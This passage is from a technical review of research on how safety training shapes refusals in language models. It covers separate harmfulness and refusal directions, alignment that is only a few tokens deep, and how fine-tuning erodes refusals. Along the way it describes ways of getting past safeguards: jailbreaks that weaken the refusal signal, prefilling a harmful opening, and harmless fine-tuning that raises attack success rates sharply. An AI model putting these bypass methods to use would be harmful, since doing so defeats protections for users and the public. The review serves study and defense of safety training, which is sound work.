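If training had changed nothing, M would be the identity matrix and c would be zero. The difference between M and the identity matrix therefore shows how training changed the activations. Pan and colleagues split this difference into perpendicular directions, ordered by strength.

In the later layers, the strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker directions responded to particular cues, such as fictional scenarios, role-play, or an insistence that the assistant be happy to help. Some cues strengthened the main refusal direction further on in the network, and others weakened it. For example, a direction that responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" weakened the refusal direction. So refusal may look like a single switch at the end of a process that combines several cues.

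Pan and colleagues say these directions developed during safety training. Their method can't quite establish that, because a linear rule can only find changes that depend on information already in the old activations. The model may have recognised fiction all along and learned during training to take it into account when deciding whether to refuse. The starting model was also instruction-tuned and could already refuse ordinary harmful requests, so the experiment shows what a second round of safety tuning adds.

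### Where in the network the changes matter

The changes vary across layers. Pan and colleagues found that SFT produced only one important direction of change in each of the first ten layers and the most around layer 20. The number fell back to one by the final layer under SFT, but kept rising under DPO. They suspect that DPO's varied answer pairs explain the difference. In the artificial language, Jain and colleagues likewise found the clearest separation in the deeper layers.

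Zhao, Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary SFT, in which the last layers' activations changed most. When they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on a further task, the weight change also rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last one.

However, the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. For OLMo2-7B, training a low-rank update in only one of the middle fifths of the network gave 37.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 28% for an update to every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models, but this changed scores on a general-knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter.

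None of these experiments measured refusals, but they are a reason not to conclude that refusal is shallow just because its effects are largest near the output. The decision to refuse may be clearest in a late layer even if the middle layers do most of the computation that produces it.

### Recognising harm and refusing are different

To refuse a harmful request, a model needs to recognise that it is harmful and act on that recognition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it and mark where the reply should begin.

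At the end of the instruction, requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer was therefore closer to other harmful requests at the first position and to harmless ones at the second. Minder and colleagues' results also suggest that the formatting tokens matter, since about 40% of their chat-only features were active mainly on them.

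Zhao, Huang and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They followed each harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and pushed the model's activations along one of the two directions. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, but the answer usually stayed at no when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though the same push made the model refuse the instruction when they gave it without the question.

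The causal evidence varies between models, however. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran a similar test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. An apparent effect of 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disappeared in a test that controlled for the size of the push.

Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal also help to explain jailbreaks. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. Jain and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks resemble safe requests, which seems to conflict with this result but may reflect which activations they measured. These were taken from the end of the request onwards, mostly in deep layers, where the decision to answer may already dominate. The model could represent a request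 as harmful earlier and still represent it like a safe one by that point.

In Zhao, Huang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning that removes refusals had little effect on the harmfulness signal. The fine-tuned model still distinguishes harmful requests but no longer refuses them. *HARC* (2026) proposes training the harmfulness and refusal directions to move together, so that it is harder to suppress one without the other.

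### What refusal inherits from pre-training

Reblitz-Richardson traced the origins of both parts in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pre-training and post-training. He found three directions that distinguish moral from neutral content and tracked them across the checkpoints. After 1,000 steps, the directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with those at the end of pre-training, and this rose to 0.999. SFT then rotated them by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, and later post-training hardly moved them.

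The refusal direction had a much weaker precursor in the base model. He extracted a direction from the base model using the same prompts that defined refusal in the tuned model, and its cosine similarity with the tuned model's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is about twice 0.070, the most he would expect from unrelated directions with similar statistics. But the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 pre-training checkpoints he tested, which suggests that pre-training wasn't gradually building the refusal direction.

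The fairer comparison for this 0.155 is 0.757, the similarity that the moral directions kept through post-training. Reblitz-Richardson compares it with the 0.999 for moral content, which covers only pre-training. The gap is still large, and noise doesn't explain it, because his estimates of the refusal direction were highly consistent across different samples of prompts.

He then tested which information the refusal decision uses. He took 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements, copied part of one request's activation into the other, and measured how far refusal and moral judgement followed. The percentages below are shares of the effect of copying the whole activation:

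| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept changing the model's judgement after it had stopped affecting refusals. A single direction for harm had about as much effect on refusal as the whole set of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and is largely unaffected by the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong.

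The evidence for that conclusion is limited. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 is also a poor model for studying refusals, since it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test. The same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result, with moral content producing 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. Models therefore seem to differ in how much of their moral knowledge their refusals use.

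The evidence is strongest that the model inherits from pretraining a broad representation of moral content and the ability to produce the harmful output that safety tuning suppresses. It probably also inherits the ability to recognize plainly harmful requests, since Chen and colleagues found that a new output layer was enough to make LLaMA-2 refuse them. This is less certain for disguised requests, which their test didn't include.

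The link from recognising harm to refusing appears to be mostly learned. Safety tuning adds a new signal to the later layers, often at the formatting tokens just before the reply, and teaches the model which cues should trigger it. As in the two-weight model with a strong feature that does not affect the output, learning such a link can be lazy even though the refusal direction is new. The chat-only features may also be learned, perhaps as detectors for particular kinds of bad request, but nobody has yet shown whether post-training created them or gave older features a new role.

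## Why does safety training act mostly on the first words of a reply?

Whether a safety-tuned model will refuse is largely settled by the time it writes its first word. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the training still affects the words that follow. The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. They then calculated the KL divergence between an aligned model's next-token prediction and its base model's at every position in each answer. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

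Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. As a result, the aligned models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% when a reply had already passed the point where a refusal normally starts.

Base models are just as consistent about refusals. Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to the same requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so Qi and colleagues gave base models similar openings and let them write the rest:

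| Opening of the reply | Harmful answers, base Llama-2 7B | Harmful answers, base Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and a base model learns this pattern in pre-training. Safety training can therefore make only the opening of a refusal more likely and rely on this pattern for the rest.

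The KL measurement uses harmful answers that the aligned model would almost never write, so it shows how the model behaves on such text rather than how much the aligned and base models differ in normal use. It also reflects all of post-training, not just safety training. As Qi and colleagues note, Lin and colleagues had already seen the difference between the two kinds of model fade over the course of ordinary replies, so the pattern isn't specific to safety.

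A low divergence per token can also add up over a long reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 nats per token early in replies from Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.5 later. If the first ten tokens averaged 1.8 and the next ninety averaged 0.5, the later tokens would contribute 45 of the total 63 nats.

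### When the base model can already finish the refusal

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the pattern by how little there is to learn after the opening. SFT raises the probability of each token in an example refusal. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words and the model gives the correct one probability p. The loss is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) for the correct word's logit and 1 − p for the other's. The size of the gradient is therefore

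√2 · (1 − p)

When a model is fine-tuned on refusals with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is larger where the model gives the correct word a lower probability. At the start of a refusal, the base model might give the correct word a probability of 0.01. If the remaining probability is all on one other word, the norm of this gradient is 1.40. Later in the refusal, if the probability of the correct word has risen to 0.99, the norm is 0.014, about a hundredth as much. The gradient for the weights also depends on how strongly the weights affect the logits, but nearly all the learning comes from the opening unless that effect is far stronger later in the reply.

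Lyu and colleagues use "autoregressive consistency" to describe a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. The same argument applies to DPO, whose gradient combines terms of this kind from a refusal and a harmful answer.

Their theorem assumes that after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training replies a probability above 1 − ε, for a very small ε. It also assumes limits on how sensitive the late predictions are to the weights and on how far training moves the weights in total. Under these assumptions, SFT and DPO leave the late predictions close to the base model's. The proof goes one training step at a time. A small gradient changes the late predictions only slightly, so the model still gives those tokens probabilities near 1, and the next gradient is small too.

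Real models are much less certain than the theorem assumes. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B became more confident after the first few tokens, but the average probability of the next token levelled off near 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and they treat the result as loose support for the theorem. But at 0.5 the formula gives 0.71, which is half its value at the start of the reply rather than a hundredth of it. Since a refusal can be more than 300 tokens long, the later tokens together could easily outweigh the first few.

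The explanation may still work if the base model is uncertain how a refusal will continue, as long as its predictions match how often each continuation appears in the example refusals, which its confidence alone doesn't show. This is because training averages gradients over many examples. If a share q of the example refusals use a particular word at some point, and the model gives that word probability p, the average gradient has size √2 · |q − p|. When two wordings are equally common in the examples and the model gives them equal probability, each example has a gradient of size 0.71, but the gradients cancel out. At the opening of a refusal, q is close to 1 and p is close to 0, so the gradients add up.

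The theorem's limit on the total weight change is a bigger problem. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the late predictions can move by at most 0.05. If the opening were no more sensitive to the weights than later positions, the probability of a refusal word could rise from 1% to at most 6% under the same limit. Safety training raises it far more than that, so the theorem can describe safety training only if the opening is much more sensitive.

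### Does the training signal weaken with position?

Bach and colleagues argue that safety training starts to change the later parts of a reply but doesn't finish. They say this is partly because later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient. They also say that early tokens affect every later prediction, so training has a stronger effect on how the model processes them.

The argument about longer context is doubtful for transformers. Attention links each token directly to all earlier ones, and every position uses the same weights, so the gradient's path doesn't grow longer with each token. The argument about early tokens is more plausible, but the effect it predicts on the weights needs measuring. Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position but report no measurements of it.

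Their main evidence is a count of "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in ordinary contexts. They see the later ones as signs of unfinished learning. However, the count is highest at the start, where safety training has had the most effect. Probabilities must sum to one, so any change to a prediction will leave some tokens base-favored.

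An intervention by Bach and colleagues gives better support. When they lowered the logits of these tokens in proportion to the gap between the aligned model and its base, harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2% in replies that had just got past the usual refusal. The aligned model must therefore still have differed from its base in a useful direction, though too weakly to change the outcome. The test doesn't show how far into a reply this difference lasts.

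### When later words can no longer change the reward

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a different explanation for reward training. A word receives a training signal only if choosing it changes how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. With two possible words, the gradient of the expected harm with respect to the first word's logit is

p · (1 − p) · (h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the expected harm of the whole reply after each word. If one word leads to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer, the difference is large. If the reply will be equally harmful either way, the gradient is zero, even when the model is completely unsure which word to choose.

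The reweighting formula for KL-penalised reward leads to the same conclusion. Once the opening has determined the reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every possible continuation by the same factor. This factor cancels out, so the tuned model continues exactly as its base would. In the earlier example, where refusals rose from 1% to 99.5%, the whole divergence of about 4.6 nats would come from the words that decide between refusing and answering.

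*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) provides some evidence that much of the preference signal is in the opening of an answer. Reward models and DPO did as well or better when trained on only the first 40% to 50% of each answer's tokens than when trained on full answers. The pattern held even for human-written answers. But half an answer is much longer than the few tokens that Qi and colleagues identified.

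Young's conclusion that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is too strong, because the proof requires later words to have no influence at all on harm. Suppose a base model that has started a harmful answer still refuses 1% of the time, and the reward treats this as a refusal. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula raises that 1% to 99.5%, just as it does at the start of a reply, so the ideal solution would be deep. Young also relates the divergence at each position to that position's influence on harm, but this result holds only when the penalty for harm is weak.

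A model may never reach the ideal solution, because it learns only from the replies it sees. Qi and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at turning back. SFT has a similar gap, since people rarely write examples that begin to comply and then refuse. (Whether adding such examples makes safety training last is a separate question.)

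### A Markov-chain view of depth

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) study how deep alignment should go in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of moving to any state depends only on the current state. In their model, some states are refusals, and each step of fine-tuning makes the chain more likely to stay in one, though by less than the step before. They conclude that enough training can make the chance of leaving a refusal state as small as the developer wants.

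Kao and colleagues give an example that starts with a 70% chance of staying in the refusal state and aims for at least 99%. By their formula, this takes 65 steps, but if we add up the changes, the probability passes 100% at the sixth step. They rescale the probabilities in their numerical experiments to prevent this, so we can learn little about real training from the figure of 65.

A 1% chance of leaving the refusal at each token may also be too high, because a 325-token refusal would then go wrong somewhere 96% of the time. The Markov chain shows how small risks build up over a reply, but as Young points out, it doesn't explain why training produces shallow alignment. Kao and colleagues build the push towards refusal into the chain from the start. They tested their ideas on only three small language models, with another small model as the judge.

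### Where the predictions differ

| Account | What produces a strong signal late in a reply | Effect of more training of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Text that the base model predicts badly | Little late change while the total update stays small |
| Bach and colleagues | Training aimed at the later positions | Late positions continue to lag behind |
| Young | A choice that still affects how harmful the reply will be | No late change once the opening has settled the harm |
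| Kao and colleagues | A push towards refusal at that depth, which the model assumes | Refusals become steadily more stable |

Training on refusals that all begin with a neutral sentence, such as a restatement of the request, could separate these accounts. If the effect of training depends on position, the largest change should still come at the start. If it depends on the base model's predictions or on which words affect the harm, the largest change should come after the neutral sentence, where refusals and answers start to differ.

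*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports something close to this. Its training teaches a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before replying. The model diverged from the base model throughout the assessment, and the divergence gradually shrank once the model had stated its decision. The divergence therefore depended on where the decision came, which fits Lyu's and Young's accounts better than a simple effect of position. However, the training was designed to have this effect, so it isn't a clean test of what ordinary safety training does.

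Standard DPO can also affect tokens beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average score was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the paper's own method, which trains the model in stages. This doesn't contradict Young's theorem, because the theorem concerns rewards for a model's own replies, while DPO trains on complete harmful answers.

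The two-word formula suggests how this could happen. DPO lowers the probability p of each word in the harmful answer, and √2 · (1 − p) grows as p falls. If a late word starts with a probability near 1, that probability may hardly change at first, then fall faster as training continues.

### Token depth and feature depth

None of these measurements shows how deep the change goes inside the network. The divergence at the first token depends only on how much the probabilities changed, and a crude rule can change them as much as careful judgement can. A model that refuses every request containing the word "kill" and a model that works out what the user intends could have identical divergence curves if every harmful test request contains "kill". But if someone asked how to kill a frozen computer program, the first model would refuse and the second would answer.

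Fine-tuning could also affect an entire reply without changing much inside the model. Training a model to use British spelling, for example, would change words throughout its replies but might require only a small adjustment to the output layer.

Even when safety training changes only the first word of a reply, that change can depend on new features in any layer, because the model processes the whole request before choosing the word. The chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found may be an example, since they strongly affected the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues themselves note that safety may have kinds of depth other than how many tokens into the reply it extends.

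A model's ability to recognise harm can also outlast its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that inserted the formatting tokens that normally come before a reply into the middle of one, then examined the activations there. The longer the reply had gone on, the more clearly those activations separated harmful from harmless content. Activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal. The model evidently had the information to recognise the harm even deep into a reply, but ordinary safety training seems to leave the link from recognising harm to refusing weak at that depth.

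## Why does later training undo safety so easily?

Developers often fine-tune a safety-tuned model again to adapt it to a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues were among the first to report this, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They found that even harmless training data had this effect. Since then, researchers have mostly disagreed about the cause.

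### What a hundred harmless examples can do

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of two chat models extra safety tuning on 256 or 10,000 examples. They then trained every copy on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

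| Model and extra safety examples | Attack success before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | MMLU before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
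| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

In the worst case, the attack success rate rose from zero to 85.7% with full fine-tuning and to 24.5% with LoRA. For a Llama model aligned with DPO instead of SFT, the rate rose from zero to 67.0%.

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is far more fragile than other abilities, but the same Llama model also fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the model lost about a third of its lead over guessing. Such a large drop after training on only 100 ordinary examples suggests that the training was harsh, and it used a higher learning rate than the extra safety tuning had. Guo and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings.

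Other runs are better evidence that safety is especially fragile. The matching Qwen model's attack success rate rose to 72.4%, while its MMLU score fell by only about 3 points. When the researchers trained the Llama model with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples, its attack success rate reached 58.8% and its MMLU score fell by only 2 points.

The researchers also fine-tuned the original chat models on science questions or news articles, then trained them on the same 100 instructions. Qwen's science score rose from 94.1 to 96.1, then fell to 91.4. In three of the four comparisons, the model ended with a lower score than it started with. The exception was Qwen on news, which kept most of a 7-point gain. Refusals may therefore be fragile partly because, like the gains that disappeared, they were learned recently.

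A small change also affects the two kinds of score differently. A model can forget facts one at a time, but a single decision to refuse or answer may cover every harmful request, so a modest shift in the logits could remove refusals for all of them.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning but no longer links that recognition to a refusal. They call this link "routing".

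Some of the evidence comes from applying the output layer to the model's intermediate states, which shows which word each layer favours for starting the response. In the safety-tuned model, the logits of refusal words overtook those of compliant words in the late layers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the logits of refusal words still rose through the network, but those of compliant words rose earlier and further.

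They then copied activations between the two models at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final-layer state from the safety-tuned Llama model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the gap between the refusal and compliance logits. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

The experiment can't show that, because the final layer is followed only by a rescaling step and the output layer, which turns the state into logits. Copying the final layer's state therefore transfers almost the whole choice of first word, and the result would be close to 100% even if all the damage were in the first layer. Copying earlier states had less effect, which is more informative. But the researchers copied the state at only one position, and the layers that follow also read the rest of the request, which the fine-tuned model had processed.

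Refusals were also easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with a short apology lowered the rate without further training, from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

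The apology result is weak evidence that anything from safety tuning survived, because base models also tend to continue an apology with a refusal, as Qi and colleagues found in their study of the first tokens of replies. The result for 10 examples is more striking, but it needs a control, because a model with no safety tuning might learn to refuse from the same 10 examples. Features from pre-training would then be enough to explain the recovery. The researchers also don't report how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, so these models may refuse too much.

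The model's recognition of harm probably still survives, since there is more direct evidence for this. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning that removes refusals leaves the harmfulness signal largely intact. It is less certain that the break happens in the last layers.

### How harmless training could bend towards harm

An older explanation is that some examples in a harmless dataset have gradients that conflict with safety. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model trained with 256 safety examples on the 100 least conflicting examples by one measure, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for random examples. By another measure, the least conflicting examples damaged the safety of the model trained with 10,000 safety examples more than random ones did. Conflicting examples can therefore worsen the loss of safety, but removing them doesn't prevent it.

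Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that the cause is the curvature of the path that training follows. Their argument starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's output probabilities change when its weights move in a given direction. If the weights move a small distance s along a direction with Fisher curvature λ, the KL divergence from the original model is about

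½ · λ · s²

A step of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5 nats when the curvature λ is 100, but only 0.00005 when λ is 0.01. Springer and colleagues assume that refusals depend on a few directions with high curvature, and that the gradient of a harmless task is at first almost perpendicular to these directions. This seems to make harmless training safe, since its first steps barely affect refusals.

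The gradient changes as the weights move, however. A model with two weights, u and s, shows how this can cause trouble. Suppose refusals depend only on s, and the loss for the new task is

−u + u · s

Both weights start at zero. The gradient for s equals u, so at first training moves only u. Once u has grown, the gradient for s is no longer zero and training pushes s down. If t is the learning rate times the number of small steps, then early in training u is about t and s is about −t²/2. The damage to refusals is therefore

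½ · λ · (t²/2)² = λ · t⁴ / 8

With λ = 100, the damage is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the new task had pushed on s directly from the start, the damage would have grown with t², so each doubling would have multiplied it by only 4.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. It assumes that the bending towards sensitive directions, which they call curvature coupling, has a strength of at least γ. The law gives a lower bound on the damage early in training and could explain why refusals seem to hold for a while and then collapse.

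The law covers a narrower range than "early in training" suggests. If the first gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions by a small amount ε, the bound on the drift is zero or negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. The estimate of damage also has an error that can grow as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small, so the law holds only where that error is negligible. The loss of alignment is "structurally inevitable", as Springer and colleagues call it, only if their conditions hold, and they did not measure γ because it required too much computation.

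Their experiments test other parts of the theory. In two small models, the Fisher information was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. They also fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning, 1.38 after full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems, 1.76 after 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.65 after bad medical advice. They then calculated how far each finished update moved the model in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap score was usually higher for the datasets that did more harm.

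The score uses the total change in weights, so it doesn't show whether the path was straight or curved. It also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score could partly mean that training moved the model further in every direction. The score didn't clearly predict harm with LoRA. LoRA training on mathematics or dialogue summaries left the Llama model's harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below where it started, so not all fine-tuning damaged safety. To test the law, researchers would have to measure the loss of safety at several points early in a run and check whether doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16 or by 4.

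### Sharp, flat or inseparable?

Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on a few directions. In the Llama chat model, the strongest direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. But extra safety tuning lowered the largest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 harmless examples then raised it again near the output. In one final-layer matrix, it grew 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

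This flatness can be consistent with the sharp geometry that Springer and colleagues describe, because curvature can be concentrated in a few directions and still be small in absolute size. Flatness also gives little protection under the fourth-power law. Damage is proportional to λ · t⁴, so if the path bends as much as before, lowering λ a hundredfold lets training continue only about 3.2 times as long before it does the same damage.

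The flattening may also come partly from how Guo and colleagues measured curvature. They squared the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. For a choice between two words, the gradient with respect to the refusal word's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. Raising p from 50% to 95% lowers the square from 0.25 to 0.0025, a hundredfold drop. If p then falls to 83%, the square rises more than elevenfold. The measured curvature could therefore change mainly because refusals became more or less likely. In that case, the new sharpness near the output would result from lost refusals rather than cause them. This doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter during harmless fine-tuning, so some of the pattern may be real.

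Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has directions of its own. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between an aligned or safety-tuned model and its base model, and used the directions in which it was largest as candidate safety directions. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the candidate directions.

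Updates along these directions affected both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than updates along random ones did. When they trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed the candidate directions from the update, both effects shrank together. When they compared the main directions of the different updates in the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, not with alignment. They conclude that training along the candidate directions has large effects in general, and that no separate safety subspace exists.

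Their result for Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed data is less clear-cut. Keeping only the top quarter of the candidate directions retained 39% of the added harmfulness, compared with about 15% for random directions, while mathematics accuracy was the same in both cases. This suggests that safety and useful learning were partly separable in their largest Qwen model, although the result needs repeating.

These experiments also don't directly test the directions that Springer and colleagues describe. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how far training had moved the weights, while the Fisher information ranks directions by how sensitive the outputs are to movement along them. Suppose safety tuning moves the weights by 10 along a direction with curvature 0.01 and by 0.5 along one with curvature 100. The formula gives the first movement an effect of 0.5 and the second an effect of 12.5. Ponkshe's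 method would rank the first direction higher because the weights moved farther along it, while a Fisher analysis would rank the second higher.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping sets of main directions. This is compatible with the studies that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, because the main directions are those in which activations vary most, and two groups can vary in all the same ways while a small, consistent difference separates them. For example, the heights and weights of two groups of people may overlap completely even if everyone in one group wears a badge. The evidence rules out an obvious safety subspace among the largest weight changes and activations, but a small one could still exist.

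### Does the model return to its pre-training?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity. They treat training as data compression and prove that when a model must also fit new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pre-training text is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

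The proof assumes the model fits all the data pooled together. In practice, developers fine-tune on the new data alone, and the weights don't directly record how much text produced them. The theorem is therefore better read as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a description of it.

Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points during SFT and trained each on the other's answers. In every comparison, training a later model back towards an earlier one gave a lower training loss than training the earlier one forward, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different answers, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier model's answers were easier to predict.

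In another experiment, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The faster loss could occur without a rebound, because safer models start further from the level that unsafe training moves them toward. If that training closes half the distance to a 20% safety rate, a model at 95% loses 37.5 points while one at 80% loses 30. But the first model would still end up safer, at 57.5% versus 50%, so the lower final safety in the experiment supports a real rebound.

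The rebound was stronger in larger models and with more pre-training data, though the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this account to individual training examples. It proposes that examples with large gradients, which the aligned model predicts worst, cause the most reversion.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different explanation of the rebound, based on how SFT changes probabilities. In the simplest version, a reply is a single token and each training step affects each token's logit separately. If S is the probability of a safe reply, one step changes it in proportion to

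S · (1 − S) · [D − S · C_safe + (1 − S) · C_unsafe]

D measures how much more the new data resemble the model's safe replies than its unsafe ones. C_safe is the sum of each safe reply's squared probability, given that the reply is safe, and C_unsafe is the same sum for unsafe replies. Each sum is high when the model nearly always uses the same wording for that kind of reply.

Suppose S is 0.95, the new data resemble neither kind of reply, and the model has 100 equally likely unsafe replies, so that C_unsafe is 0.01. If it always refuses in the same words, C_safe is 1 and the bracket is about −0.95. If it has 10 equally likely refusals, C_safe is 0.1 and the bracket is about −0.09, so safety falls only a tenth as fast. This is because SFT lowers each token's logit in proportion to its current probability while raising the logits of tokens in the data. Unrelated data therefore most strongly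 suppress whatever the model is most certain to write. The formula has no term for pre-training, and a strongly misaligned model should rebound towards good behaviour in the same way.

Huang and colleagues safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the same harmful requests with four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers in 10 styles. Models trained on narrower sets of refusals lost their safety faster, including when the later training used ordinary Alpaca instructions. To account for differences in starting safety, the researchers compared models at the same safety rate. Models fine-tuned to be misaligned also returned quickly to normal when trained on good answers.

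Guo and colleagues' results fit this account better than the idea that more safety training causes a stronger rebound. They repeated their experiment with a second harmless dataset, which gives four comparisons across the two model families. In all four, the model with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the chat model without them, but the model with 10,000 ended up safer than the one with 256. A larger set will usually contain more varied requests and refusals, though the researchers didn't vary diversity separately from size.

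Huang and colleagues also found that reversing safety training doesn't fully return the model to its earlier state. They gave Gemma-2-2B safety training of different lengths, then reversed it until the safety rate matched the starting model's. In one series of runs, the starting model gave each token of the safety data an average probability of about 25%. After 1,024 steps of safety training and the reversal, the average was about 35%. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. A simple pull towards pre-training doesn't explain why these effects outlast the safe behaviour.

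### What fast reversal says about features

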